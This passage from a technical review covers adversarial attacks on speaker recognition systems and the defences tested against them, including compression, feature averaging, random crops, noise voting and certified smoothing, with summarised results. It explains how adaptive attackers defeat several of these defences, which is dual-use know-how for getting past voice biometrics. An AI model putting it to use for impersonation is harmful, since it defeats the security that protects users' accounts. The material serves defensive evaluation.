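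Speaker recognition may differ in degree, since pooling averages over the whole segment, but an attacker can average over the 160 positions in a 10 ms hop just as easily. The order of operations also matters. If the system adds half a hop of silence and then trims the waveform to the speech onset, trimming removes the offset. The offset remains if the system computes frames first and then drops the silent ones, as the x-vector system does.

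### Changing the speaking rate

Speaking-rate normalisation estimates how fast someone is talking and stretches or compresses the recording to a standard rate. Unlike alignment normalisation, which selects the samples to keep, it changes the samples or their spacing throughout the recording.

A perturbation aligned at the start of a recording drifts out of alignment after a rate change, as happens with the speed changes in the transfer attack QFA2SR. Simple resampling also shifts the pitch and resonances that help identify the speaker. Pitch-preserving methods overlap or repeat short pieces of the waveform, which can shift frames by different amounts across the recording.

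Rate normalisation changes the speech and the perturbation together, so it doesn't correct the speech offset either. It may also discard information about the speaker. Tomashenko and colleagues' recogniser identified people from the durations of their speech sounds alone, and normalising with a single rate factor removes the overall tempo, though it preserves the relative durations.

No result discussed here measures how well rate normalisation works as a defence, and attackers may be able to adapt to it. Random speed changes during optimisation raised QFA2SR's success rate, and an attacker could include the defender's rate changes in the same way. If the system estimates the rate from the attacked audio, a tester should also check whether the perturbation can alter the estimate.

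### Twenty-two transformations before and after adaptation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison of preprocessing for speaker recognition in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, and released their test platform, SpeakerGuard. They tried 22 transformations, none of which standardises where the audio is cut. Seven smooth, filter, round or add noise to the waveform, seven are forms of audio compression, and eight are versions of a new method that compresses the acoustic features.

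The first target was an older statistical recogniser that identified ten enrolled speakers. It was right on 99.8% of 1,000 clean recordings. The attacks only had to make it name someone else, with no sample changed by more than 0.002 of full scale in most of them. Four used gradients:

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the result within the limit.
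- Two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack use a loss that compares the scores of the competing speakers. One follows the same procedure as PGD, and the other minimises the perturbation's total energy instead of obeying a fixed limit.

In three further attacks, the attacker could only submit audio and observe the output. FAKEBOB estimates gradients from scores, SirenAttack searches with a swarm of candidate solutions, and Kenansville decomposes the recording and discards some of the components.

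The table gives identification accuracy in per cent against attackers who ignored the defence. The last column shows what changed when attackers took the defence into account.

| Transformation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | When the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0.0 | 19.8 | – |
| Rounding the samples | 86.8 | 67.2 | 91.3 | Weaker against both kinds of access |
| Added noise | 89.2 | 81.2 | 95.4 | Gradient attacks get past it; most score-based ones still fail |
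| Median smoothing | 83.9 | 24.5 | 71.5 | Weaker against both kinds of access |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 92.7 | 2.7 | 76.4 | FAKEBOB lowers accuracy to 23.1 |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 0.0 | 71.1 | FAKEBOB lowers accuracy to 54.2 |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 0.0 | 32.0 | Gradient attacks get past it; FAKEBOB does worse |
| Feature compression | 94.0 | 20.8 | 85.5 | Gradient attacks get past it; score-based ones mostly fail |

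Some transformations seemed effective partly because the attacks were weak. FAKEBOB stops as soon as it succeeds, so its perturbations only just change the decision, and a small disturbance can reverse that change. PGD continues after it succeeds and produces errors with a much wider margin. Average smoothing, low-pass filtering and variable-bit-rate compression were useless against PGD, even when the attacker didn't know about them.

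### Getting past steps without useful gradients

Rounding and compression have no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged or makes it jump. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets the attacker work around this. The attacker runs the real step *g* to compute the output, but uses the gradient of a smooth substitute ĝ to decide how to change the input:

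$$\nabla g(x) \approx \nabla \hat g(x).$$

Chen, Zhao and colleagues used the simplest substitute, ĝ(*x*) = *x*, which treats the step as if it did nothing. For randomised defences, they applied expectation over transformation. An attacker without the model's parameters can instead use natural evolution strategies, which add noise to many copies of the input and estimate the gradient from how the scores vary.

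The simple substitute worked against rounding and variable-bit-rate compression, but did not make the fixed-limit attacks stronger against constant-bit-rate compression. This failure is only weak evidence that constant-bit-rate compression is robust, because an attacker who knows the defence can still run the ordinary attack. Unadapted 100-step PGD left accuracies of only 0% to 23% with the five constant-bit-rate methods. Without a fixed limit, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeded against these methods with louder perturbations, which for AAC and MP3 were still 33 to 35 dB below the speech.

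Timing may partly explain why the substitute failed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that compressed audio no longer lines up with the original in time, so the compression is far from "doing nothing". They attribute this to how the methods distribute bits, and propose aligning the two signals before approximating the gradient. Many encoders also add a fixed delay. If the delay isn't a whole number of hops, it shifts the frames relative to the audio. Some of the apparent benefit of compression could then come from this accidental offset, which an informed attacker can train for. A tester can check for this by removing the delay and repeating the attack.

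*WaveGuard* (2021) also reports that an informed attacker cannot easily bypass compression based on human hearing, but it studies speech recognition and uses the compression to detect attacks by comparing transcripts.

### Averaging similar frames

Feature compression, the new method in SpeakerGuard, works on the acoustic features after framing. It treats each frame as a point whose coordinates are the frame's features, groups similar points and replaces each group with its average:

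1. For *N* frames and a chosen ratio *r*, set the number of groups to *K* = ⌈*rN*⌉.
2. Choose *K* frames at random as starting centres.
3. Assign frames to groups by k-means, a standard procedure that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and recomputing the centres.
4. Pass the *K* group averages to the rest of the recogniser as a shorter sequence of frames.

With the best ratio of 0.2, a 3 s segment of 298 frames becomes 60 averages. Plain k-means ignores time, so one average may combine frames from the beginning and end of the segment, and the order of the averages can change between runs. Warped k-means, a variant that preserves time order, performed about equally well overall.

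The step can go at four points in the feature processing. In the statistical recogniser, it was most effective at the beginning, before the system adds values for how the features change over time. Accuracy there was 20.8% under 100-step PGD and 94.0% on clean speech, compared with 1.1% and 99.4% when the step came immediately after those values were added. The comparison isn't exact because the later position used a different ratio, 0.1. At the earlier position, differences between neighbouring averages no longer describe how the voice changes over time, which may explain part of the loss on clean speech.

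Averaging cancels some of the changes an attacker makes to individual frames, but it doesn't correct alignment, because the frame positions are already fixed when grouping starts. Grouping also changes how much each moment counts, because a group of two frames and a group of twenty each produce one average. For example, if a short disturbance covers ten of 298 frames and those ten form five of the 60 groups, its share of the pooled frames rises from 3.4% to 8.3%. Whether this happens in practice is untested, but a tester should include short, loud perturbations as well as quiet ones that cover the whole recording.

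### Where the 13.62 points come from

Feature compression alone did not stop informed gradient attacks. It did much better with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked recordings:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

The inner step searches the permitted perturbations *S* for the one that gives the highest loss on recording *i*, and the outer step adjusts the model parameters θ to lower that loss. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a small convolutional network that identifies 251 speakers and tested it on 2,887 recordings. All the attacks in the table take the defence into account, and the figures are percentage accuracies.

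| Training and preprocessing | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 95.67 | 53.83 | 85.63 | 0.03 |
| With rounding | 95.74 | 64.08 | 79.84 | 0.31 |
| With added noise | 95.57 | 59.22 | 94.69 | 39.80 |
| With average smoothing | 93.59 | 43.12 | 83.55 | 0.03 |
| With median smoothing | 92.76 | 44.13 | 76.38 | 0.17 |
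| With downsampling | 95.32 | 44.06 | 79.91 | 0.69 |
| With feature compression | 97.81 | 85.50 | 98.08 | 39.94 |

Combining two defences can be worse than using one alone. Adding downsampling or either kind of smoothing to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points.

Feature compression's apparent advantage of nearly 32 percentage points fell to 13.62 when Chen, Zhao and colleagues strengthened the attack. On 1,000 of the recordings, they tuned the number of steps, the step size and the number of random draws averaged at each step. Accuracy then levelled off at 60.62% with feature compression and 47.0% without it, a relative improvement of 29%. With 1,000 recordings, this difference is too large to be sampling error.

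The attack also had to average 275 random groupings at each of 100 steps, so it ran the model 27,500 times instead of 100. For added noise, about 50 draws per step were enough.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to this randomness, because the model sees each training recording grouped in many ways and so learns from more varied attacks. The comparison with added noise fits this explanation, but a version with fixed starting centres would test it more directly. They also tried an attack designed for feature compression, which repeats frames so that grouping should reproduce the attacked sequence. Grouping recovered nearly the same frames but in a different order, and the attack did worse than averaging over random groupings.

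A Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded against the combined defence almost every time when its perturbation was about 16 dB below the speech. The experiment covers only identification among speakers the network was trained on, and only untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network picks any wrong speaker. It doesn't show how often an impostor could pass a verification threshold.

### Rebuilding the waveform

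Resynthesis defences generate a new waveform and pass it to the recogniser. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks…* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds on x-vector networks: a generative model adapted from image research, another designed for speech, and the vocoder Parallel WaveGAN. A vocoder produces a waveform from a spectrogram, which records how much energy each frequency band has in each frame. The spectrogram omits phase, so the vocoder has to supply it.

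Any change a perturbation makes to the energies is already in the vocoder's input. The defence therefore works only to the extent that a network trained on natural speech fails to reproduce unnatural details, and it cannot correct a bad cut.

Joshi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defence, and used exact gradients through the whole system where they could and BPDA elsewhere. The vocoder combined with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, gave an average accuracy of 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended system. Chen, Zhao and colleagues object that the attacks did not properly account for the randomness of the added noise, a flaw that can make a defence look stronger than it is. The 93% depends partly on that noise, so it may be too high.

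### What a perturbation remover must know

In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) ask whether a defender can recover the original speech as well as the speaker's identity. They classify perturbation removers by how much information about the attack is available. An ignorant remover is built without any. A semi-informed remover has access to the attack algorithm and can be trained on pairs of original and attacked recordings. A well-informed remover is trained jointly with the network that generates the perturbations.

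The table shows results for male speakers under an iterative gradient attack on ECAPA-TDNN. "Other model" means that a different network verifies the same attacked recordings. The last column gives the level of the original speech relative to the remaining error in the waveform, so higher is better.

| Processing | Remover's knowledge | EER, attacked model | EER, other model | Speech above error |
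|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean speech | – | 1.21% | 1.21% | – |
| None, attacked speech | – | 56.74% | 18.01% | 31.23 dB |
| Added noise | None | 13.03% | 5.92% | 23.92 dB |
| Vocoder | None | 13.69% | 13.93% | Not comparable |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | None | 56.63% | 18.10% | 31.29 dB |
| Denoiser trained on attacked speech | Attack algorithm | 30.67% | 5.50% | 35.10 dB |

Preprocessing can improve speaker decisions without restoring the waveform. Adding noise moved the audio further from the original but lowered the equal error rate on the attacked model more than the trained denoiser did. A denoiser trained on ordinary noise had no effect, probably because a perturbation 31 dB below the speech doesn't resemble the noise it learned to remove.

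The vocoder output could not be aligned with the original sample by sample, so the waveforms could not be compared. The vocoder also damaged the speech. A transcription system had a word error rate of 8.75% on the vocoder output, compared with 4.82% on the attacked speech and 4.08% on clean speech. On the other recogniser, the vocoder lowered the equal error rate only from 18.01% to 13.93%. These tests used the vocoder without random noise and measured verification, so they don't contradict the 93% reported by Joshi and colleagues, but they make it harder to attribute that result to the vocoder alone.

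Knowing the attack algorithm helped most when a single trained network generated all the perturbations. Removing these perturbations lowered the equal error rate for male speakers from 18.62% to 1.21%, the same as for clean speech. The network applies the same mapping to every recording, so another network can learn to reverse it. An iterative attack optimises each perturbation separately, which leaves less of a pattern to learn.

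Training the attack and the remover jointly removed the perturbations almost completely. This is useful for privacy, where a speaker hides their identity and lets a trusted recipient restore the voice, but an attacker has no reason to train with the defender. The attacks in the other tests did not take the remover into account, so those results don't show how well a trained remover would work against an attacker who optimises through it.

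### Comparing the options

The clean-accuracy figures in the table come from different tasks, so they are comparable only between rows for the same recogniser. "Statistical" and "convolutional" refer to the two SpeakerGuard models.

| Option | Effect on timing | Clean accuracy | Resistance to an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment normalisation | Corrects leading silence as precisely as the detector allows; leaves the speech offset | Not measured | Unknown; a known fixed rule makes the cut predictable |
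| Fixed half-hop offset | Moves all frames by half a hop | Word error rate changed by at most 5% in speech recognition | None expected; the attacker can cancel it |
| Random offset within a hop | Moves all frames by an unknown fraction | Word error rate changed by at most 8% in speech recognition | Almost none in five speech recognition examples; unknown for speakers |
| Rate normalisation | Stretches or compresses speech and perturbation together | Not measured; may remove speaker cues | Unknown |
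| Smoothing and filtering | No deliberate change | 83.9–98.1%, from 99.8% (statistical) | Poor |
| Constant-bit-rate compression | Can shift or distort the time axis | 88.6–96.8%, from 99.8% (statistical) | Poor against PGD even without adaptation |
| Feature compression with adversarial training | Fewer frames, possibly reordered; no correction of the cut | 97.81%, against 95.67% for adversarial training alone (convolutional) | 60.62% accuracy under tuned PGD, against 47.0% |
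| Vocoder with added noise | New waveform, not aligned by sample | Vocoder alone raised word errors on attacked speech | 93% average accuracy reported; the attacks may have been too weak |
| Trained perturbation remover | No deliberate change | Not measured | Unknown |

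## Randomising segments and combining several answers

A system can randomise some of its choices about how to cut segments on every attempt, instead of following a fixed, predictable rule. It can also process several versions of a recording and combine the answers.

| What the system randomises | What the attacker can no longer predict | What the attacker can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the segment | Which part of the perturbation the segment contains, and where the frames fall on it | Any stretch of audio that most segments contain |
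| Length of the segment | How much of the segment the perturbation fills, and how often the system repeats a short recording | The range of possible lengths |
| Noise added to the audio | The exact features of each frame | The timing, and the average effect of the noise |
| Several copies, with a vote | Which versions of the audio get a vote | Every copy comes from the same attacked recording |

The random draws must be hard to guess. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, a study of image classifiers, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) stress that the random numbers must come from a cryptographic generator with a secret key. A script that resets its random seed before each recording would cut the same file in the same place every time.

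### How often a random crop contains the disturbance

Suppose a 4 s recording contains a disturbance from 1.75 s to 2.25 s, and the system picks a 2 s crop at random, with every start time from 0 to 2 s equally likely. The crop contains the whole disturbance if it starts between 0.25 s and 1.75 s, which has probability 1.5/2 = 0.75. A 3 s crop can only start between 0 and 1 s, so it always contains the whole disturbance.

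For a recording of length *L*, a crop of length ℓ and a disturbance from *a* to *b*, the probability is

$$P = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \min(a,\, L-\ell) - \max(0,\, b-\ell)\big)}{L-\ell}.$$

The table also shows how much of the crop the disturbance fills on average.

| Crop length | Contains all of it | Contains none of it | Average share of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s (no cropping) | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
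| 3 s | 100% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 2 s | 75% | 0% | 23.4% |
| 1 s | 16.7% | 50% | 16.7% |

Cropping to 2 s makes the disturbance more prominent. Even the worst crop for the attacker contains half of it (0.25 s), which is 12.5% of the segment, the same share as in the whole recording. Since pooling mostly ignores order, moving the disturbance within the segment does not necessarily weaken it either. Only the 1 s crops often miss the disturbance, and when one contains all of it, the disturbance fills half the segment.

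The position of the disturbance strongly affects how often a random crop includes it. If the same disturbance ran from 0 to 0.5 s, a random 2 s crop would miss it completely 75% of the time. An attacker who knows the cropping rule would therefore put the disturbance in the middle, or repeat it through the whole recording so that it fills every crop.

A random start also shifts the frame boundaries, but only if the system chooses the start by sample, before computing the features. At 16 kHz, a 2 s crop of a 4 s recording has 32,001 possible starts. If the system computes the features first and then picks a run of frames, there are only about 200 possible starts, and each frame still contains the same samples.

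Randomising the segment length adds little uncertainty. If segments last between 2 s and 3 s, a half-second disturbance that falls entirely within one fills between 16.7% and 25% of it, which is a narrow range for an attacker to cover. The operator also needs a threshold that suits every length, because scores can depend on how much speech the segment contains. Shorter segments reduce accuracy even without an attack. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the error at least doubled each time the segment length was halved from 2 s downwards.

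### What is known about random crops under attack

A search of arXiv found no tests of random segment starts as a defence in speaker recognition. Borodin and colleagues use random windows, but to measure accuracy on ordinary speech.

The closest evidence comes from image classification. Sharad and colleagues examined a defence by Guo and colleagues that takes 30 random crops of an image, rescales them and averages the predictions. Cropping and rescaling move the perturbation, which is meant to stop it from working. When attackers did not take the defence into account, the defended model classified 45–65% of images correctly under a single-step gradient attack and 40–65% under a Carlini–Wagner attack.

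Attackers who knew the defence defeated it by averaging over random crops and approximating gradients where necessary. They also defeated a classifier that takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies. But Sharad and colleagues found that attackers needed more steps or a larger perturbation when the defence used more randomness. The researchers suggest that random defences may still help when the attacker must work in real time or keep the perturbation very small.

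A random crop may disturb an attack on a speaker recogniser with plain pooling even less than it disturbs an attack on an image classifier, which may rely on where things are in the picture. This is an untested guess.

### What a vote adds if the crops are independent

Suppose the system takes five crops and an attack succeeds on each with probability *q*, independently of the others. Under a majority vote, the attacker needs at least three successes:

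$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{5-k}.$$

If the system requires all five crops to accept, the probability is *q*⁵.

| Success on one crop | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.078 |

A majority vote over five crops makes an attack less likely to succeed if it usually fails on a single crop, and more likely if it usually succeeds. Requiring the system to accept all five crops is much stricter, but it also rejects more genuine users. If the system accepts a genuine user on 95% of crops, a majority vote accepts that user 99.9% of the time, while the stricter rule does so only 77.4% of the time.

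The strict rule also helps anyone who wants to avoid being recognised, because one rejected crop is enough. With five crops and a success rate of 0.4 per crop, they succeed 92% of the time. Retries weaken the rule against impostors. If each attempt uses five fresh crops, an impostor with a 0.078 chance per attempt has about a 55% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

The way the system combines the answers also matters, because averaging lets a strong disturbance in one crop outweigh the others. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, one crop scores 0.90 and four others score 0.35 each. The average is 0.46, so a system that averages scores accepts the claim, whereas a majority vote rejects it by four to one.

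### Why a shared perturbation breaks the independence assumption

All five crops come from the same attacked recording. For one fixed recording, five random draws are independent, but the chance of success can differ a lot between recordings. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that the attack on recording *i* works on a randomly drawn crop. The attacker's success rate under the strict rule is then the average of the fifth powers, which is at least as large as the fifth power of the average:

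$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i^5 \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i\Big)^5 .$$

The cases below all have an average success of 0.6 on one crop.

| How success varies between recordings | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every recording | 0.683 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 for half of them, 0.3 for the rest | 0.577 | 0.296 |
| 1 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 0.600 | 0.600 |

In the last case, extra crops do not help, because the attack works on either all the crops of a recording or none. Real attacks may well come close to this. Two random 2 s crops of a 4 s recording overlap by 1.33 s on average, and an attacker who optimises over random shifts is trying to bring $Q_i$ close to 1. A tester should therefore run many crops of each recording and report how $Q_i$ varies, instead of raising an average to the fifth power.

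The same dependence means that the strict rule rejects fewer genuine users than the 77.4% acceptance rate suggests, because a clear recording tends to pass on every crop. If each crop is accepted 95% of the time, the true acceptance rate is between 77.4% and 95%.

Non-overlapping crops would make the votes less alike. Five separate crops of a 4 s recording last 0.8 s each, so a half-second disturbance can reach at most two of them, too few for a majority. But the recogniser is far less accurate on 0.8 s of speech, and a perturbation that runs through the whole file still reaches all five crops.

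### Averaging scores over noisy copies

A speaker recognition defence that does combine several answers uses noise instead of crops. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Voting for the right answer*, argue that adversarial recordings occupy small "blind spots" of the model, so that most nearby recordings get the right decision. Their system makes *K* copies of the test recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each and averages the scores, including that of the original:

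$$s_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} s_k .$$

They call this voting, although it averages scores and doesn't count decisions.

They tested it on a Fast ResNet-34 with attentive pooling, using 27,720 VoxCeleb1 trials to set the threshold and another 10,000 for the attacks. The attacker takes five gradient steps and changes each sample by at most ε in total. An impostor tries to raise the score, and a genuine speaker tries to lower it. The table shows false acceptance and false rejection rates in per cent with 50 noisy copies, against attackers who don't know about the defence. Both ε and the noise level σ appear to be in steps of 16-bit audio, where full scale is 32,768.

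| Defence | No attack: accepted / rejected wrongly | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 / 2.56 | 71.83 / 74.92 | 89.38 / 91.94 |
| Median filter | 0.98 / 19.55 | 6.30 / 40.80 | 12.35 / 55.42 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.16 / 3.32 | 10.62 / 16.78 | 29.66 / 42.52 |
| Noise, σ = 60 | 2.14 / 4.95 | 4.63 / 10.74 | 9.43 / 21.77 |
| Noise, σ = 120 | 1.61 / 8.12 | 2.54 / 12.18 | 3.60 / 16.67 |

The improvement is large, and about ten copies gave most of it. Some of the drop in false acceptances probably occurs because noise lowers all scores while the threshold stays fixed, not because the added noise helps escape blind spots. As we would expect from this, louder noise lowers false acceptances and raises false rejections even without an attack. Resetting the threshold on noisy speech would show how much of the protection remains.

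The evidence that the defence works against attackers who know about it is much weaker. In the test with such attackers, the system used only five noisy copies, with σ = 60 and ε = 5. False acceptances rose from 10.66% to 13.29% when the attacker knew about the defence, and false rejections rose from 24.68% to 27.75%. But the attack took only five steps and used about six scores per step, or some 30 gradient computations. In the SpeakerGuard tests by Chen and colleagues, an attacker needed about 50 draws at every step to handle added noise properly.

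Wu and colleagues also tried more steps, and the error rates levelled off after about ten. They see this as a sign that the noise obstructs the attack, but a stronger test would also increase the number of draws per step. They say in their conclusion that they were not familiar with adaptive attacks when they wrote the paper, and they leave stronger ones to future work. Their results are therefore good evidence that the noise protects against attackers who ignore it, but only weak evidence that it protects against others.

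The noise does not change the cut or the position of the frames, so these results also say nothing about random crops.

### Randomised smoothing with a single copy

Randomised smoothing is a more formal version of the noisy vote. Given a classifier *f*, the smoothed classifier returns the answer that *f* gives most often under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

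Joshi and colleagues used this idea for speaker identification but drew only one noisy copy per decision, because more copies did not improve their results. Their test used 40 speakers and 1,283 recordings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and noise and perturbation limits as fractions of full scale.

| Training | σ | Clean | Iterative attack, limit 0.01 | Iterative attack, limit 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner |
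|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real noise and echoes only | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Real noise and echoes only | 0.2 | 87.3 | 82.2 | 9.5 | 87.3 |
| Gaussian noise added | 0 | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise added | 0.2 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 18.9 | 96.9 |
| Gaussian noise added | 0.4 | 92.5 | 91.9 | 44.8 | 93.1 |

Training with noise hardly helped until the system also added noise to the test recordings. The noise had to be about ten times as large as the perturbation limit to stop the iterative attack. Wu and colleagues needed a similar ratio to get low error rates.

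Performance on clean speech fell much more in speaker verification. Adding noise at σ = 0.1 and then applying a vocoder raised the equal error rate from 2.20% to 21.29%. The vocoder alone raised it only to 3.08%, so most of the increase came from the noise. Picking one of 40 known speakers is a far easier task than verification, so the 98.0% in the table is a poor guide to how much accuracy a login system would lose.

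Since each decision used a single copy, these are measured accuracies and not guarantees. A stronger attack could still lower them.

### What a certificate guarantees

With enough noisy copies, smoothing can provide a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the decision on a given recording. If the leading answer has a probability of at least *p* > ½ under the noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with

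$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the perturbation's total energy, *R* is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.9, *R* is 1.28σ. The proof works because a perturbation that is small compared with the noise hardly changes the distribution of noisy recordings, and so can't change the vote by much.

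The system estimates *p* from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius it can certify. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds with 10,000 copies per clip and a failure probability of 0.001. Their median radius at every noise level was 3.20σ, the largest that 10,000 copies can certify, because even a unanimous vote only proves that *p* is at least 0.99931. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 3.81σ.

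Korzh, Karimov and colleagues adapted the method to speaker embeddings in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (AAAI 2025). They say they know of no earlier provable guarantees for speaker recognition, but *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) had already reported certified accuracy for speaker identification, using a small convolutional network that first sorts speakers by gender.

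The system of Korzh and colleagues averages the embeddings of many noisy copies into a vector *g*(*x*), and finds the two nearest stored voices, $c_1$ and $c_2$. It then computes

$$\varphi = \frac12 + \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1-c_2\rangle}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\varphi).$$

If the two voices are equally close, φ is ½ and the radius is zero. The radius grows as *g*(*x*) moves towards $c_1$. The system keeps adding copies, up to 100,000, until it can tell which two voices are nearest. If it still can't, it gives no answer. Before calculating the radius, it lowers φ slightly to allow for sampling error.

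The tests used 3 s recordings from 118 speakers, a database of 1,118 enrolled speakers and σ = 0.01. Without smoothing or attacks, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0% of recordings correctly and a network from the Pyannote toolkit identified 88.3%. Smoothing raised the equal error rate from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the Pyannote network. Certification took about 120 s with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 s with Pyannote, apparently per recording.

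Certified accuracy is the share of recordings that the system identifies correctly with a radius above a given size. Korzh and colleagues plot it for σ = 0.01 over radii of only a few thousandths. To see why the radii are so small, suppose the averaged embedding has a dot product of 0.6 with the right voice and 0.1 with the runner-up, and the two stored voices are at right angles. Then φ is 0.677. Allowing for sampling error with 100,000 copies reduces it to 0.671, which gives a radius of 0.0044.

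If samples range from −1 to 1, a perturbation of this size spread evenly over 3 s changes each sample by 0.00002, about two thirds of one step in 16-bit audio. This is 68 dB below speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05. The attacks in earlier sections were mostly between 8 and 35 dB below the speech. A perturbation that changes every sample by 0.002, the limit in most of the SpeakerGuard attacks, would be about 100 times the certified radius.

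The certificate can also fail by chance, since it depends on random samples. Korzh and colleagues bound this probability by

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1},$$

where *K* is the number of enrolled speakers and α the error allowed in each estimate. With their default of α = 0.001 and 1,118 speakers, the bound is 67%, which is far too weak for a guarantee. The true failure rate is probably much lower, because the estimates are cautious. Reducing α to about one in a million would bring the bound down to roughly 0.1% and widen the allowance for sampling error by only about 40%.

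Accuracy under the tested attacks was much higher than certified accuracy, but stronger attacks might narrow the gap. The method covers only identification. It needs two competing voices to compare, so it does not apply directly to verification, where a single score has to pass a threshold. It also does not help against cloned voices.

### Why a different cut falls outside the guarantee

A bound on added energy covers every position of the perturbation within the certified segment. Shifting the perturbation while the speech stays in place does not change the perturbation's energy, provided it remains inside the segment, so it is still within the certified radius. The certificate therefore covers the speech offset introduced earlier.

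Changing the segment offset is different, because it changes the speech samples too. Let $x_d$ be the segment that starts *d* samples later. Ignoring the edges,

$$\lVert x_d - x\rVert_2^2 = 2\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2\,(1-\rho_d),$$

where $\rho_d$ is the correlation between the waveform and its shifted copy. Even a correlation of 0.99 makes the difference only 17 dB quieter than the speech itself, or about 350 times the radius in the example. The listener hears the same voice, but the proof treats the shifted recording as a very large perturbation.

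A new cut therefore needs its own certificate. Korzh and colleagues similarly note that, for speech, a guarantee for one recording does not apply to another recording of the same person. A 3 s segment can start at 16,001 points in a 4 s recording. At 30 s per certificate, certifying every possible segment would take more than five days.

The order of processing also determines what the certificate covers. Park and colleagues crop or pad each clip by a fixed rule before they add noise, so their radius applies to the cropped or padded clip. If a speaker recogniser cuts the segment before adding noise, an attacker might evade the certificate with a perturbation smaller than the radius by moving the detected onset. If the system instead adds noise to the whole recording and runs the detector on each noisy copy, the certificate covers the detector and recogniser together, including any change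 in the cut that a small perturbation causes. However, noise loud enough for a useful radius could make the detector unreliable.

Proving robustness to time shifts requires randomness in time. Korzh and colleagues consider it feasible to certify against other kinds of change by using different random distributions. For shifts, counting crops gives a simple bound. Suppose a system takes a vote over all 32,001 possible 2 s crops of a 4 s recording. If someone adds *d* samples of silence at the front and the system drops the same number at the end, all but *d* of the crops are identical to crops of the original. The share of votes for any answer then changes by at most *d*/32,001, which is 0.25% for half a hop and 5% for 0.1 s. An answer with 60% of the votes therefore keeps its majority after a shift of 0.1 s.

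A system that draws only five crops estimates this share very roughly. The bound also applies to whichever answer is most common before the shift, including a wrong one if the perturbation already causes that wrong answer on most of the crops.

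## Checking whether a decision survives different cuts

A vote combines the answers from several crops into one decision. A detector can instead check whether those answers agree. If they disagree too much, the system rejects the recording or asks the person to speak again. This should work because a genuine voice is present throughout the recording, while a perturbation may depend on details that a small change destroys.

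### Measuring disagreement

Let $s_0$ be the score of the original recording against the enrolled voice, and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the scores of *K* cropped or altered copies. A simple measure of disagreement is

$$D = \max_k |s_0 - s_k| .$$

The system flags a recording if *D* exceeds a limit. The operator can set this limit without examples of attacks, by choosing a value that only a small share of genuine recordings exceed.

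In the following invented example, the system accepts scores of at least 0.40 and flags recordings with *D* above 0.15. Each crop keeps three quarters of the recording.

| Recording | Whole | Four crops | *D* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, 4 s | 0.72 | 0.69, 0.66, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Genuine, 1.2 s | 0.51 | 0.28, 0.45, 0.19, 0.38 | 0.32 | Flag |
| Attack fitted to one cut, 4 s | 0.58 | 0.21, 0.34, 0.12, 0.29 | 0.46 | Flag |
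| Attack fitted to many cuts, 4 s | 0.61 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.55, 0.59 | 0.06 | Accept |

The short genuine recording is unstable because each crop has only 0.9 s of speech. Raising the limit to 0.35 would clear it and still catch the first attack, but scores rarely separate so neatly in practice. The operator could set a looser limit for short recordings, but attackers could then exploit it by submitting short recordings.

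The second attack passes because *D* measures whether a decision is stable, not whether it is right.

### Comparing transcripts of the opening and the whole

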